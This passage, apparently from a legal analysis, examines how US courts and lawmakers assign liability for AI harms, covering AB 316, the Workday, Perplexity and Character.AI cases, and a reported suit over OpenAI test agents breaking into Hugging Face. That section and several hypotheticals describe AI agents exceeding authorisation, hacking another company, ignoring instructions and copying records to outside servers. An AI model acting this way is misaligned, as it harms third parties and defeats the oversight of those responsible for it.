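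The staff's worked example is a much easier case. A company called XYZ Corp. skips safety tests on its navigation software, and a self-driving car speeds up at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. The staff go through the elements of negligence and conclude that the pedestrian could win under existing law. They write that under AB 316 the claim would succeed if the pedestrian showed flaws in XYZ's design or testing. The pedestrian already had to show that, so the bill adds very little when the company was careless.

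### Who objected, and what changed

TechNet, a network of technology executives, complained that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked creating strict liability. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill put "the cart before the horse" by barring a defence before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. The privacy committee's staff replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability, and asked what recourse victims would have if a company could blame its AI.

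By June 2025 the opponents had narrowed their objection. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that they understood the aim but feared courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI behaved. On 2 September senators added the list of defences that remain open. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that this had removed the opposition. The final votes were 38–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

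The amendment also undid part of the bill's purpose. Staff had earlier written that defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably", and that the bill was meant to prevent this. The September analysis repeats that sentence, although by then the bill expressly allowed evidence about foreseeability. A defendant can no longer rely only on the claim that the AI acted on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have expected it to act as it did, which was always the better argument. The industry groups may have changed their position because they did not expect to lose much, though the bill would also have been hard to defeat after passing the Assembly 70–1.

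The people behind AB 316 used different names for AI. The privacy committee's staff wrote that AIs "are tools used by human beings". In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Krell referred to "AI products". The Children's Advocacy Institute compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't blame the dog. They all wanted the same rule, so the name can't have led them to it. The legislature accepted that AI can act autonomously, defining it in the bill as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and decided that this should not excuse anyone.

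### Who broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets. The case is unusually close to the bank-hacking stories because the agents committed an offence that their developer had not asked for.

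California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. Associated Press reporter Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes both the complaint and OpenAI's response. The independent evaluator METR had already published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Other press coverage includes Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, for The Wall Street Journal, and ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). These accounts do not all make the same party the actor:

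| Who is writing | Who or what acts | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in July | Nobody | "unprecedented cyber incident" |
| OpenAI's spokesperson, in November | Nobody; the activity belongs to a model | "misaligned model activity" |
| METR | The agents | "OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack" |
| Boone | The AI system | "hacked into another company on its own" |
| Wells | The agents | "rogue OpenAI agents" |
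| ABC News | OpenAI | "endangered the public" (quoting Bonta) |
| Bonta, in the complaint | OpenAI | "OpenAI has developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" |

Boone's sentence is a clear example of agentive wording, though the Dr. A.I. experiment gave little reason to think that such wording protects a company. Some editors seem to have been uneasy about such wording. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) puts "rogue" in quotation marks, and Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) does the same with "autonomous".

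A simpler explanation is that METR's report describes the agents as the actors because they were what METR agreed to study. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, the investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. All other questions were out of scope, which would include whether OpenAI's managers had been careless. Anyone who used the report to decide who was responsible would therefore lack evidence about the managers' conduct.

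Bonta's wording became more pointed during the autumn. At the start of October, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) said his office was investigating incidents resulting from the operations "of OpenAI and its" AI models. By November, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) referred to "OpenAI's unsafe experiments". Wells reports that at a press conference Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines".

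But he does not deny that the agents acted autonomously. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint describes about 700 autonomous agents. Their autonomy is part of the accusation, because testing the models without adequate monitoring was more reckless if OpenAI knew they might ignore instructions.

### Whether AB 316 comes into it

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. He is seeking court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution and the surrender of profits. Neither Xinhua's nor Boone's report on the suit mentions AB 316.

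That isn't surprising, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new reason to sue. It would matter only if OpenAI argued that the agents, not the company, had caused the harm. Publicly, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri instead said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously.

Even if OpenAI did blame its agents, AB 316 might not apply, because the section covers harm "to the plaintiff". The plaintiff here is acting for the public, and Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered, is not a party. A lawsuit by Hugging Face would fit the text much better.

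The autonomy defence would also leave unanswered Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which is a large part of the case. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive depends on what its staff knew and said, not on who carried out the attack.

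The argument that could matter is foreseeability. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's word "unprecedented" suggests the opposite. If enough of the 80 incidents happened before July and were similar enough to the attack, OpenAI will find it hard to say that nobody foresaw it. If most were minor or came later, OpenAI has a credible argument, and AB 316 would allow it.

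### Would the barred defence have won?

No court is known to have accepted the defence that an AI acted on its own. Senate staff found no successful example in 2025, and the OpenAI case is too new to have produced a ruling. This is only weak evidence that the defence would fail, since hardly anyone seems to have argued it properly. In Moffatt, the employee who represented Air Canada gave no reasons for it.

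The legal principles are better evidence, and they mostly count against the defence. An independent event usually excuses a careless defendant only if it was unforeseeable. When a company is careless because it gave an unreliable AI too much freedom, the AI's misuse of that freedom is the risk that made the company careless, so it cannot also excuse the company. If the AI's act was unforeseeable, AB 316 still lets the defendant argue this, and the defendant may win.

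The Senate Appropriations Committee noted that removing a defence might help plaintiffs and encourage more lawsuits, but it could not estimate how many. The Children's Advocacy Institute expected less litigation, because companies would no longer spend years on motions and appeals over an unsettled legal question. The most likely benefit seems to be a modest saving in legal costs. Jurors will still hear that the AI chose the harmful act, because that evidence is relevant to foreseeability, so the ban probably won't change how they see the AI.

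AB 316 would do more if courts began to treat AI systems as legal agents. An employer can escape vicarious liability when an employee does something unrelated to the job, and a deployer could argue the same about an assistant that strayed far from its instructions. The privacy committee's staff anticipated this "rogue AI" argument, which could win because it has a respectable basis in the law on employees. AB 316 would probably block it because it amounts to saying that the AI caused the harm on its own, although a determined lawyer could present it as one of the "other" affirmative defences that the section leaves open.

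## Workday's hiring software: a vendor treated as an agent

In July 2024 a federal court in California treated Workday, an AI company, as a legal agent, at least for the purpose of letting a lawsuit go ahead. Workday supplies software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting one.

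Hewlett Packard turned him down for a post whose listed qualifications matched the contract work he was already doing there. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m., which suggested that software had made the decision.

Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. The federal laws against discrimination in hiring bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it (Law and the Workplace, *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action*, 2024). His new complaint called Workday an employment agency, an "indirect employer" and an agent of the employers that used its software. According to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief supporting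 all three theories.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California accepted only one of Mobley's three theories of Workday's liability. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But the anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and Lin held that this could cover Workday. She therefore did not need to decide whether it was an indirect employer.

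The label "agent" changed the outcome in this case, at least for now. If the statutes had not mentioned agents, Mobley's federal claims would have depended on the untested "indirect employer" argument.

### What the employer hands over

Under Lin's test, a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring or firing. How the company performs the function doesn't matter. Lin relied partly on *Spirt*, a 1982 appeals court ruling about an outside administrator of retirement benefits. She also gave two examples of suppliers that would not be agents.

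| Supplier | What the supplier or its software does | Agent of the employer? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet maker | Sorts people by birthdate, after which the employer filters out everyone over forty | No |
| Email provider | Delivers the employer's rejections | No |
| Benefits administrator in *Spirt* | Calculates pensions from mortality tables that favour men | Yes |
| Workday, as Mobley describes it | Rejects some applicants and recommends others | Yes |

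Lin distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision. She pointed out that, under Workday's argument, the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculations.

She also worried that in some cases nobody would be liable. At the hearing she described a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. Because the employers wouldn't know, they would not be discriminating intentionally. If the law did not cover the vendor, the applicants would have nobody to sue for intentional discrimination.

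Under the test, a vendor like Workday is more likely to be liable if its software makes more of the decision, which is the reverse of Air Canada's argument.

Many products will be hard to classify. Suppose a program ranks 500 applicants and leaves every rejection to a recruiter, who has time to read only 20 applications. The other 480 people lose their chance because of the ranking. Lin counted recommending candidates as part of the hiring function, so the vendor is probably an agent, though its liability would then be affected by how many applications the recruiter reads.

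Workday also argued that the word "agent" in these statutes only makes employers liable for what their agents do and does not let anyone sue the agents themselves. Lin replied that Workday had raised this too late and that the statutes' plain wording contradicted it. An earlier ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above hers, had protected individual supervisors from such claims, but she thought its reasons, which included sparing people with limited resources, did not apply to a company like Workday. The Ninth Circuit had not decided the question for outside companies, so this part of her ruling could still be overturned on appeal.

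### The company or the software?

Lin called Workday, rather than its software, the agent. If the software were the legal agent, its principal would presumably be the employer using it, and Workday could argue that the employer should pay. Because Workday is the agent, Mobley can sue it as though it were an employer. Employers can still be held liable too, because they cannot avoid the law by delegating. Connecticut has also barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

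Law firms differed in how carefully they identified the agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) correctly identified it as the software developer. Proskauer's *Job Applicants' Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* wrote that employers had allegedly delegated the screening to "Workday and its AI screening tools", although Lin named only Workday in the sentence Proskauer was quoting.

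But Lin's own wording makes the confusion easy. Elsewhere in the order she wrote that customers delegate hiring functions to "the algorithmic decision-making tools provided by Workday", and that nothing in the statutes distinguishes between "an automated agent versus a live human one". Someone who saw only that last phrase could easily conclude, wrongly, that a federal court had recognised software as a legal agent.

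### The case in 2026

Lin had to assume in 2024 that Mobley's allegations were true, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported in June 2026 that the court had again refused to dismiss claims against Workday.

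The plaintiffs want to bring a class action, and BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives March 2027 as the hearing date. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse the class action and to break up the group of 15,000. Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny. It adds that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them.

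These filings are about whether thousands of people can sue together, but the same facts bear on the delegation test, which calling Workday a vendor doesn't settle. Workday looks more like the spreadsheet maker if customers actually set the criteria and make the decisions, and more like the pension administrator if recruiters rarely go beyond the candidates its software recommends.

### Consent, control and responsibility

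Outside discrimination law, agency depends on the *Restatement*'s stricter conditions of consent and control. Control includes being able to give the agent instructions as the work goes on. Lin asked what employers had handed over to Workday rather than what they could tell it to do. She noted that nobody alleged that customers had tight control over Workday, and treated this as a reason for making Workday liable as well. This did not contradict the *Restatement*, because agency doesn't require tight control.

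Once an agency relationship exists, contracts that the agent had authority to make bind the principal. Authority is actual if the principal gave it, and apparent if the principal led the other side to believe the agent had it. Suppose a furniture shop tells its buyer to spend no more than $5,000, and he orders goods for $6,000. The shop is probably bound if it had presented him as its buyer and the supplier had no reason to suspect a limit. An employer's vicarious liability does not release the employee, so a cyclist injured by a careless parcel driver can sue both the driver and the parcel company.

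All of this assumes consent and an agent that can owe duties and be sued for breaking them, so the *Restatement* treats a computer program as a mere instrument. A malfunction that neither the program's designer nor its user expected has the same legal consequences as a fault in any other instrument.

Under this rule, a deployer can't claim that its program exceeded its authority, because the program never had any. But the victim must again rely on the rules for tools and products.

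The rule also assumes that someone is using the instrument. *Machines Without Principals* describes existing machines as "agents or instruments" of people and companies, without the distinction the *Restatement* draws between the two words. But the paper suggests that fully autonomous machines may be quite different.

### The "electronic agent"

American legislators called software an agent before the *Restatement* appeared in 2006. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, calls a program an "electronic agent" if someone uses it to start or answer a transaction without human review. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable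 to the person to be bound.

The drafters wanted to remove a doubt about consent. A contract requires agreement, and a warehouse whose computer reorders stock at night has not consciously agreed to anything. They therefore treated what the program does as the act of its user. Their commentary described the electronic agent as a tool of the user, so the warehouse would owe the same money if the law had called its computer an "automated tool".

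This can be harsher on the user than real agency law. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant to buy one printer cartridge and it orders forty. A human assistant who did that would have exceeded their authority, and to hold the customer to the order, the shop would have to show that the customer had made the assistant appear authorised. An electronic agent's order probably counts as the customer's own, unless another rule, such as the law of mistake, releases the customer.

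The drafters foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously and left courts room to adapt the definition. But both statutes cover transactions, not accidents, so the business whose records an assistant deleted could not use them to claim its $100,000.

### Treating AI like an employee

Some legal scholars want to apply the part of agency law that would help that business. Anat Lior, for example, argued in 2020 that the people or companies behind an AI should answer for the harm it does, as an employer answers for its staff.

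The best argument for holding the deployer liable is that a company shouldn't be able to reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with a program. Judge Lin reasoned similarly that if the law covered only human decision-makers, employers could move decisions about hiring, firing and pay to outside software and leave workers with little recourse. The deployer also profits from the AI and is usually better able than the victim to insure against its mistakes.

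California's legislative staff raised the difficulty of defining the scope of an AI's job when they discussed "rogue" AI. Under the *Restatement*, an employer is not vicariously liable for an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An AI assistant that deletes records while tidying a database is clearly doing its job, though badly. If it stopped tidying and began copying the records to an outside server, a court would have to decide whether it intended to serve the deployer, and the law has no settled way to determine a program's intent.

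It is also unclear who the employer is. When one company lends a worker to another, courts ask which of them controlled the work that caused the harm. With an AI, the developer, the deployer and the person who typed the instruction may each have controlled a different part of the work. Defendants could also try to avoid liability by comparing the AI to an independent contractor, as one mock juror in effect did.

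Other critics might ask why a chatbot's deployer should face a stricter rule than the operator of a lift, who is liable in negligence only for carelessness. The argument about replacing clerks meets this objection only where an AI does work an employee would otherwise have done. It's much weaker for a program that checks millions of transactions a second, which no employee could do.

### Risky agents without intentions

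In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid the question of what an AI intended. They start with areas such as copyright, free speech and criminal law, where liability can depend on the actor's state of mind. Current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a company that uses them might escape liability where a human's intention would have counted.

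Ayres and Balkin propose using objective standards. A court could presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. Ayres and Balkin stress that AI programs "are not the responsible actors", so in practice the standards would bind people and companies. In copyright, for example, a developer that had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement would have a defence, and courts would not have to examine every output separately.

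"The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" has "agents" in its title, but its approach is closer to the rules for products. It compares a chatbot that defames someone to a defectively designed product, not to a reckless journalist. American law makes it hard for public figures to sue journalists because the fear of lawsuits could silence journalists, but a program has no such fear.

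Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to exclude people like him. Knowing about a discriminatory effect is not enough. She let his disparate impact claims continue because these require evidence that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, but not evidence of intent. Employment law already had this objective standard, so nobody had to decide what the software intended. Fraud requires a knowing or reckless falsehood, and its victims would usually have no such alternative.

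Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the concept of intention and let courts find it in some AI conduct for particular legal purposes, without making AI a legal person. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. Jones Walker, a law firm that summarised the article, explains that they separate an AI's legal status from the question of which human or company its conduct should be attributed to. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability through systems that act independently but are not legal persons.

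Ayres and Balkin limited their premise, that AI programs lack intentions, to the programs of 2024, and it is weaker now that agents routinely plan long tasks. Their conclusion holds up better, because a court can require a company to take reasonable care whether or not its program has intentions. Gervais and Nay's approach would matter more where a statute still requires intent.

Presuming intent from foreseeability raises a different problem. If millions of people use a system, its developer can foresee that almost every kind of mistake will happen to somebody. The presumption would then come close to strict liability for the largest developers, even where lawmakers required intent so that people would not be liable for accidents.

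### Whose shopping agent?

The problem of intent came up again when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user, and Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. It also sued under a similar California law.

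Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case about a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. In her view, Perplexity was probably entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Agency law allows for this distinction, since a customer can authorise a friend to buy something without entitling the friend to enter a shop that has banned them.

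On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction. They reasoned that "whoever" means a person, while the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They still had to decide whose tool it was. Amazon argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions belonged to Perplexity, whose servers direct it. Perplexity replied that the program has no intent beyond its user's instructions.

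The judges decided that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The browser runs on the user's own computer, and Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions but do not contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges therefore did not decide whether the user's authority is enough. Perplexity had argued that it was, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*.

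The kind of statute probably mattered more than the word "tool". If the judges had called the Assistant a legal agent, they would still have had to decide whether its principal was the user or Perplexity, and the route taken by the data would have been just as relevant. Courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and the judges feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. Lin was interpreting civil rights laws, which courts read broadly to protect people. This difference explains much of why a software company lost the argument in her court and won it in the Ninth Circuit.

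The Ninth Circuit also declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. A user who "accesses" Amazon through the Assistant doesn't necessarily bear the loss if it orders forty cartridges.

On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling leaves room for such a challenge, because the judges did not say what they would decide if new facts showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough to enter Amazon's servers itself.

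The new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The judges had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and shows its users a message saying that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violates conditions they agreed to. If those conditions forbid customers to send an AI, a customer who sends one breaks them whether the law calls the AI an agent or a tool.

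## Character.AI: a chatbot app treated as a product

Derek Mobley could argue that Workday was an agent because the anti-discrimination statutes contain that word. Megan Garcia, who sued the makers of a chatbot app after her son's death, had to argue that the app was a product to bring claims under Florida's law on defective products. That law comes largely from judges, and the state's highest court had never decided whether it covers software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida partly accepted that the app was a product and let most of the lawsuit continue.

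### Sewell Setzer and the app

Character.AI lets people chat with "Characters", which may be fictional people, celebrities or personas that other users have written. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded its developer, Character Technologies, after leaving Google. Google had refused to release their earlier chatbot to the public because of its safety and fairness policies. The Characters stutter, type "uhm" and show an ellipsis as though composing a reply, and many insist they are real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds.

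Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The case never reached trial, so what follows is his mother's account, which Conway had to treat as true. He grew attached to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of their conversations were sexual. He spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app thought social media was the cause. In February 2024, five days after his parents took his phone away, he found it, exchanged affectionate messages with one of the Characters and killed himself.

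Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google for product liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and several other wrongs. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, and that product liability did not apply because the app was a service.

### Whose speech?

Character Technologies claimed that its users had a right to receive what the Characters wrote, not that it had a right to speak. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller rely on the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. She added in a footnote that the chatbot has no such rights of its own because it is not a "person", citing a 1983 ruling about a talking cat. She did not consider anywhere else whether the AI might be an entity with rights.

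The company still had to show that the Characters' output was speech. It compared the Characters to video game characters and to people on social media, but Conway objected that it never explained why the comparisons were apt. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves its decisions to an AI. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could have argued the point again later.

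As in the Workday case, the software's independence weakened the company's legal position, because the less any human decided what a Character would write, the harder it was to find a human message to protect.

### Why software fits badly

Strict liability for defective products developed around physical goods. Florida follows a 1965 summary of American case law that gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the word. Its successor defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption" and also includes things like electricity when people buy and use them in a similar way. Someone who chats with an online service may never receive anything tangible.

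Another obstacle is that strict liability usually doesn't cover services. A patient whose dentist drills the wrong tooth normally has to prove carelessness, because strict liability was meant for makers who can test one design and spread the cost of injuries over thousands of sales. A chatbot is like a service in that the company runs it on its own computers for each customer and may charge a monthly fee, but millions of people get the same design, as with a product.

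Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. A mother who blamed her son's suicide on the game Dungeons & Dragons lost her case in 1990, and the families of a school shooter's victims lost their case against the makers of the games, films and websites he had used. If publishers were strictly liable for whatever readers did with their books, few would publish anything risky.

In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers who trusted it had needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products. It called the charts technical tools, compared them to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might belong in the same category. Here the word "tool" supported strict liability, whereas it usually implies the opposite when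 applied to AI.

### Separating the app from its words

Conway got past the older cases by separating the app's design from the content of the conversations. She relied on a Florida trial court's ruling in a similar case involving the ride-hailing company Lyft. Someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the driver's app was distracting. The court held that the app was a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not any idea it expressed.

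Garcia's complaint contained both sorts of allegation:

| What Garcia complained about | Design or content? |
|---|---|
| The app did not check users' ages | Design |
| Users could not exclude indecent material | Design |
| The app had no way to report a problem | Design |
| Characters imitated human mannerisms | Design, according to Conway |
| Characters had sexual conversations with Sewell | Content |
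| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content |

Conway held that Character A.I. was a product only for Garcia's design claims. She reasoned that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* goes further than the order did. A George Mason University presentation (2026) is closer to the order, describing the app as something that "may be considered" a product.

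Little precedent supports this step. Besides the Lyft decision, Conway quoted a recommendation from a case against the dating app Grindr, and acknowledged that the recommendation never took effect because the parties ended the case. Other courts had disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. A California state judge decided in March 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, but did not rule on features such as its newsfeed. A federal judge in the same state later examined platforms' features individually and found some similar enough to physical goods to count as products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes Garcia as applying the same approach to a chatbot.

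The distinction between the app's design and its words works well for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a Character says. Human mannerisms are much harder to classify, because a typed "uhm" is a design choice that reaches the user as words. Claims that the chatbot should have answered differently are hard to classify for the same reason.

The imaginary business that lost its records would have an easier time with a product claim, because the harm came from the assistant's ability to erase a live database, not from anything it wrote. Jake Moffatt would probably have lost a product claim against Air Canada, because his complaint was about a false statement, but he won on negligence.

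### What the label is worth

Garcia pleaded both product liability and negligence, as most plaintiffs do. The elements overlap a good deal:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Does it need a "product"? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design | The design was defective and the defect caused the harm | Yes |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | The maker gave no adequate warning of a danger that was known or could have been, and a warning would have prevented the harm | Yes |
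| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the harm | No |

States use different tests for whether a design is defective. Florida courts mainly ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test would have suited Garcia's case, because parents can reasonably expect an app rated for twelve-year-olds not to have sexual conversations with their children. California plaintiffs can use that test or a second one. Under the second, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. Shifting this burden to the company may be the most valuable effect of calling an app a product in California, because the company holds most of the evidence.

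The product label matters less for failure-to-warn claims. A company need only warn about dangers that were knowable, so the strict liability version of the claim is close to negligence. Either version fails if a warning would have made no difference, for example because the parents already knew the risk. Character Technologies argued that Garcia should have alleged that she usually read warnings or monitored her son's technology. Judge Conway found no authority for this requirement and accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept him off the app if she had known of its dangers.

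Conway allowed Garcia's negligence claim to proceed without relying on the product label. The companies argued that they owed Sewell no duty, since under Florida law a duty to prevent suicide usually depends on custody of the person, as in a hospital. Conway agreed that they had no custody of him, but held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She also allowed the claims for deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment to proceed. She dismissed outright only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact.

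Product law also helped Garcia pursue a claim against Google, which did not make or distribute the app. A component supplier can be liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied computing power the app could not run without, and Conway thought that was enough for now. Without product law, Garcia would have relied on her other theory, that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, which would require her to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known.

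If Conway had called the app a service, Garcia would still have had a lawsuit, but she would have had to prove carelessness and would have had a weaker claim against the richest defendant. Nobody can tell whether calling it a product changed what she received.

Garcia's case against Character.AI and Google was settled before a jury could decide whether the product was defective. The companies were refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 they agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement also covered suits by other families. Fortune (2026) found no admission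 of liability in the filings and no details of the terms. In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, Garcia's co-counsel Meetali Jain had welcomed the 2025 ruling as a step towards holding the companies accountable for "marketing a defective product".

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide at 16, and his parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they plead both defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and under negligence. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, they can still pursue the negligence claims.

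In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI mostly disputed causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statements that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. This defence does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Jurors might see the repeated prompts to seek help as a safeguard that worked, or they might see a badly designed system that detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation.

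The Raines' case is now one of a group. In February 2026 the California Superior Court, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), ordered the coordination of lawsuits against OpenAI from around the state, twelve by National Law Review's count. The title describes the plaintiffs' claims. The order is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

Courts have dealt with the label in quite different ways:

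| Case | What happened | Product label |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs v. Meta (California state court, 2023) | Judge found Facebook more like a service | Refused, with some features left open |
| Social media cases (California state court, 2023) | Strict liability claims dismissed, negligence claims continued | Refused |
| Social media cases (federal court, 2023) | Judge examined the features one by one | Accepted for some features |
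| Garcia (federal court, 2025) | Most claims continued until settlement | Accepted for design claims |
| K.G.M. v. Meta (California jury, March 2026) | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent | Not needed |
| Soelberg v. OpenAI (federal court, April 2026) | Judge refused to dismiss because of a parallel state lawsuit | Irrelevant to that argument |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware state court, July 2026) | Defamation claim continued | Not needed |

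The jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube is the best evidence that plaintiffs can win without classifying the platform as a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending product liability to social media, calls the verdict a landmark, but the jury reached it by finding that the companies had been negligent in designing addictive features. Strict liability would presumably have made the case easier to prove.

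In the Soelberg case, the family of a man who killed his mother and himself says ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected the argument that a second suit in state court should end the federal one.

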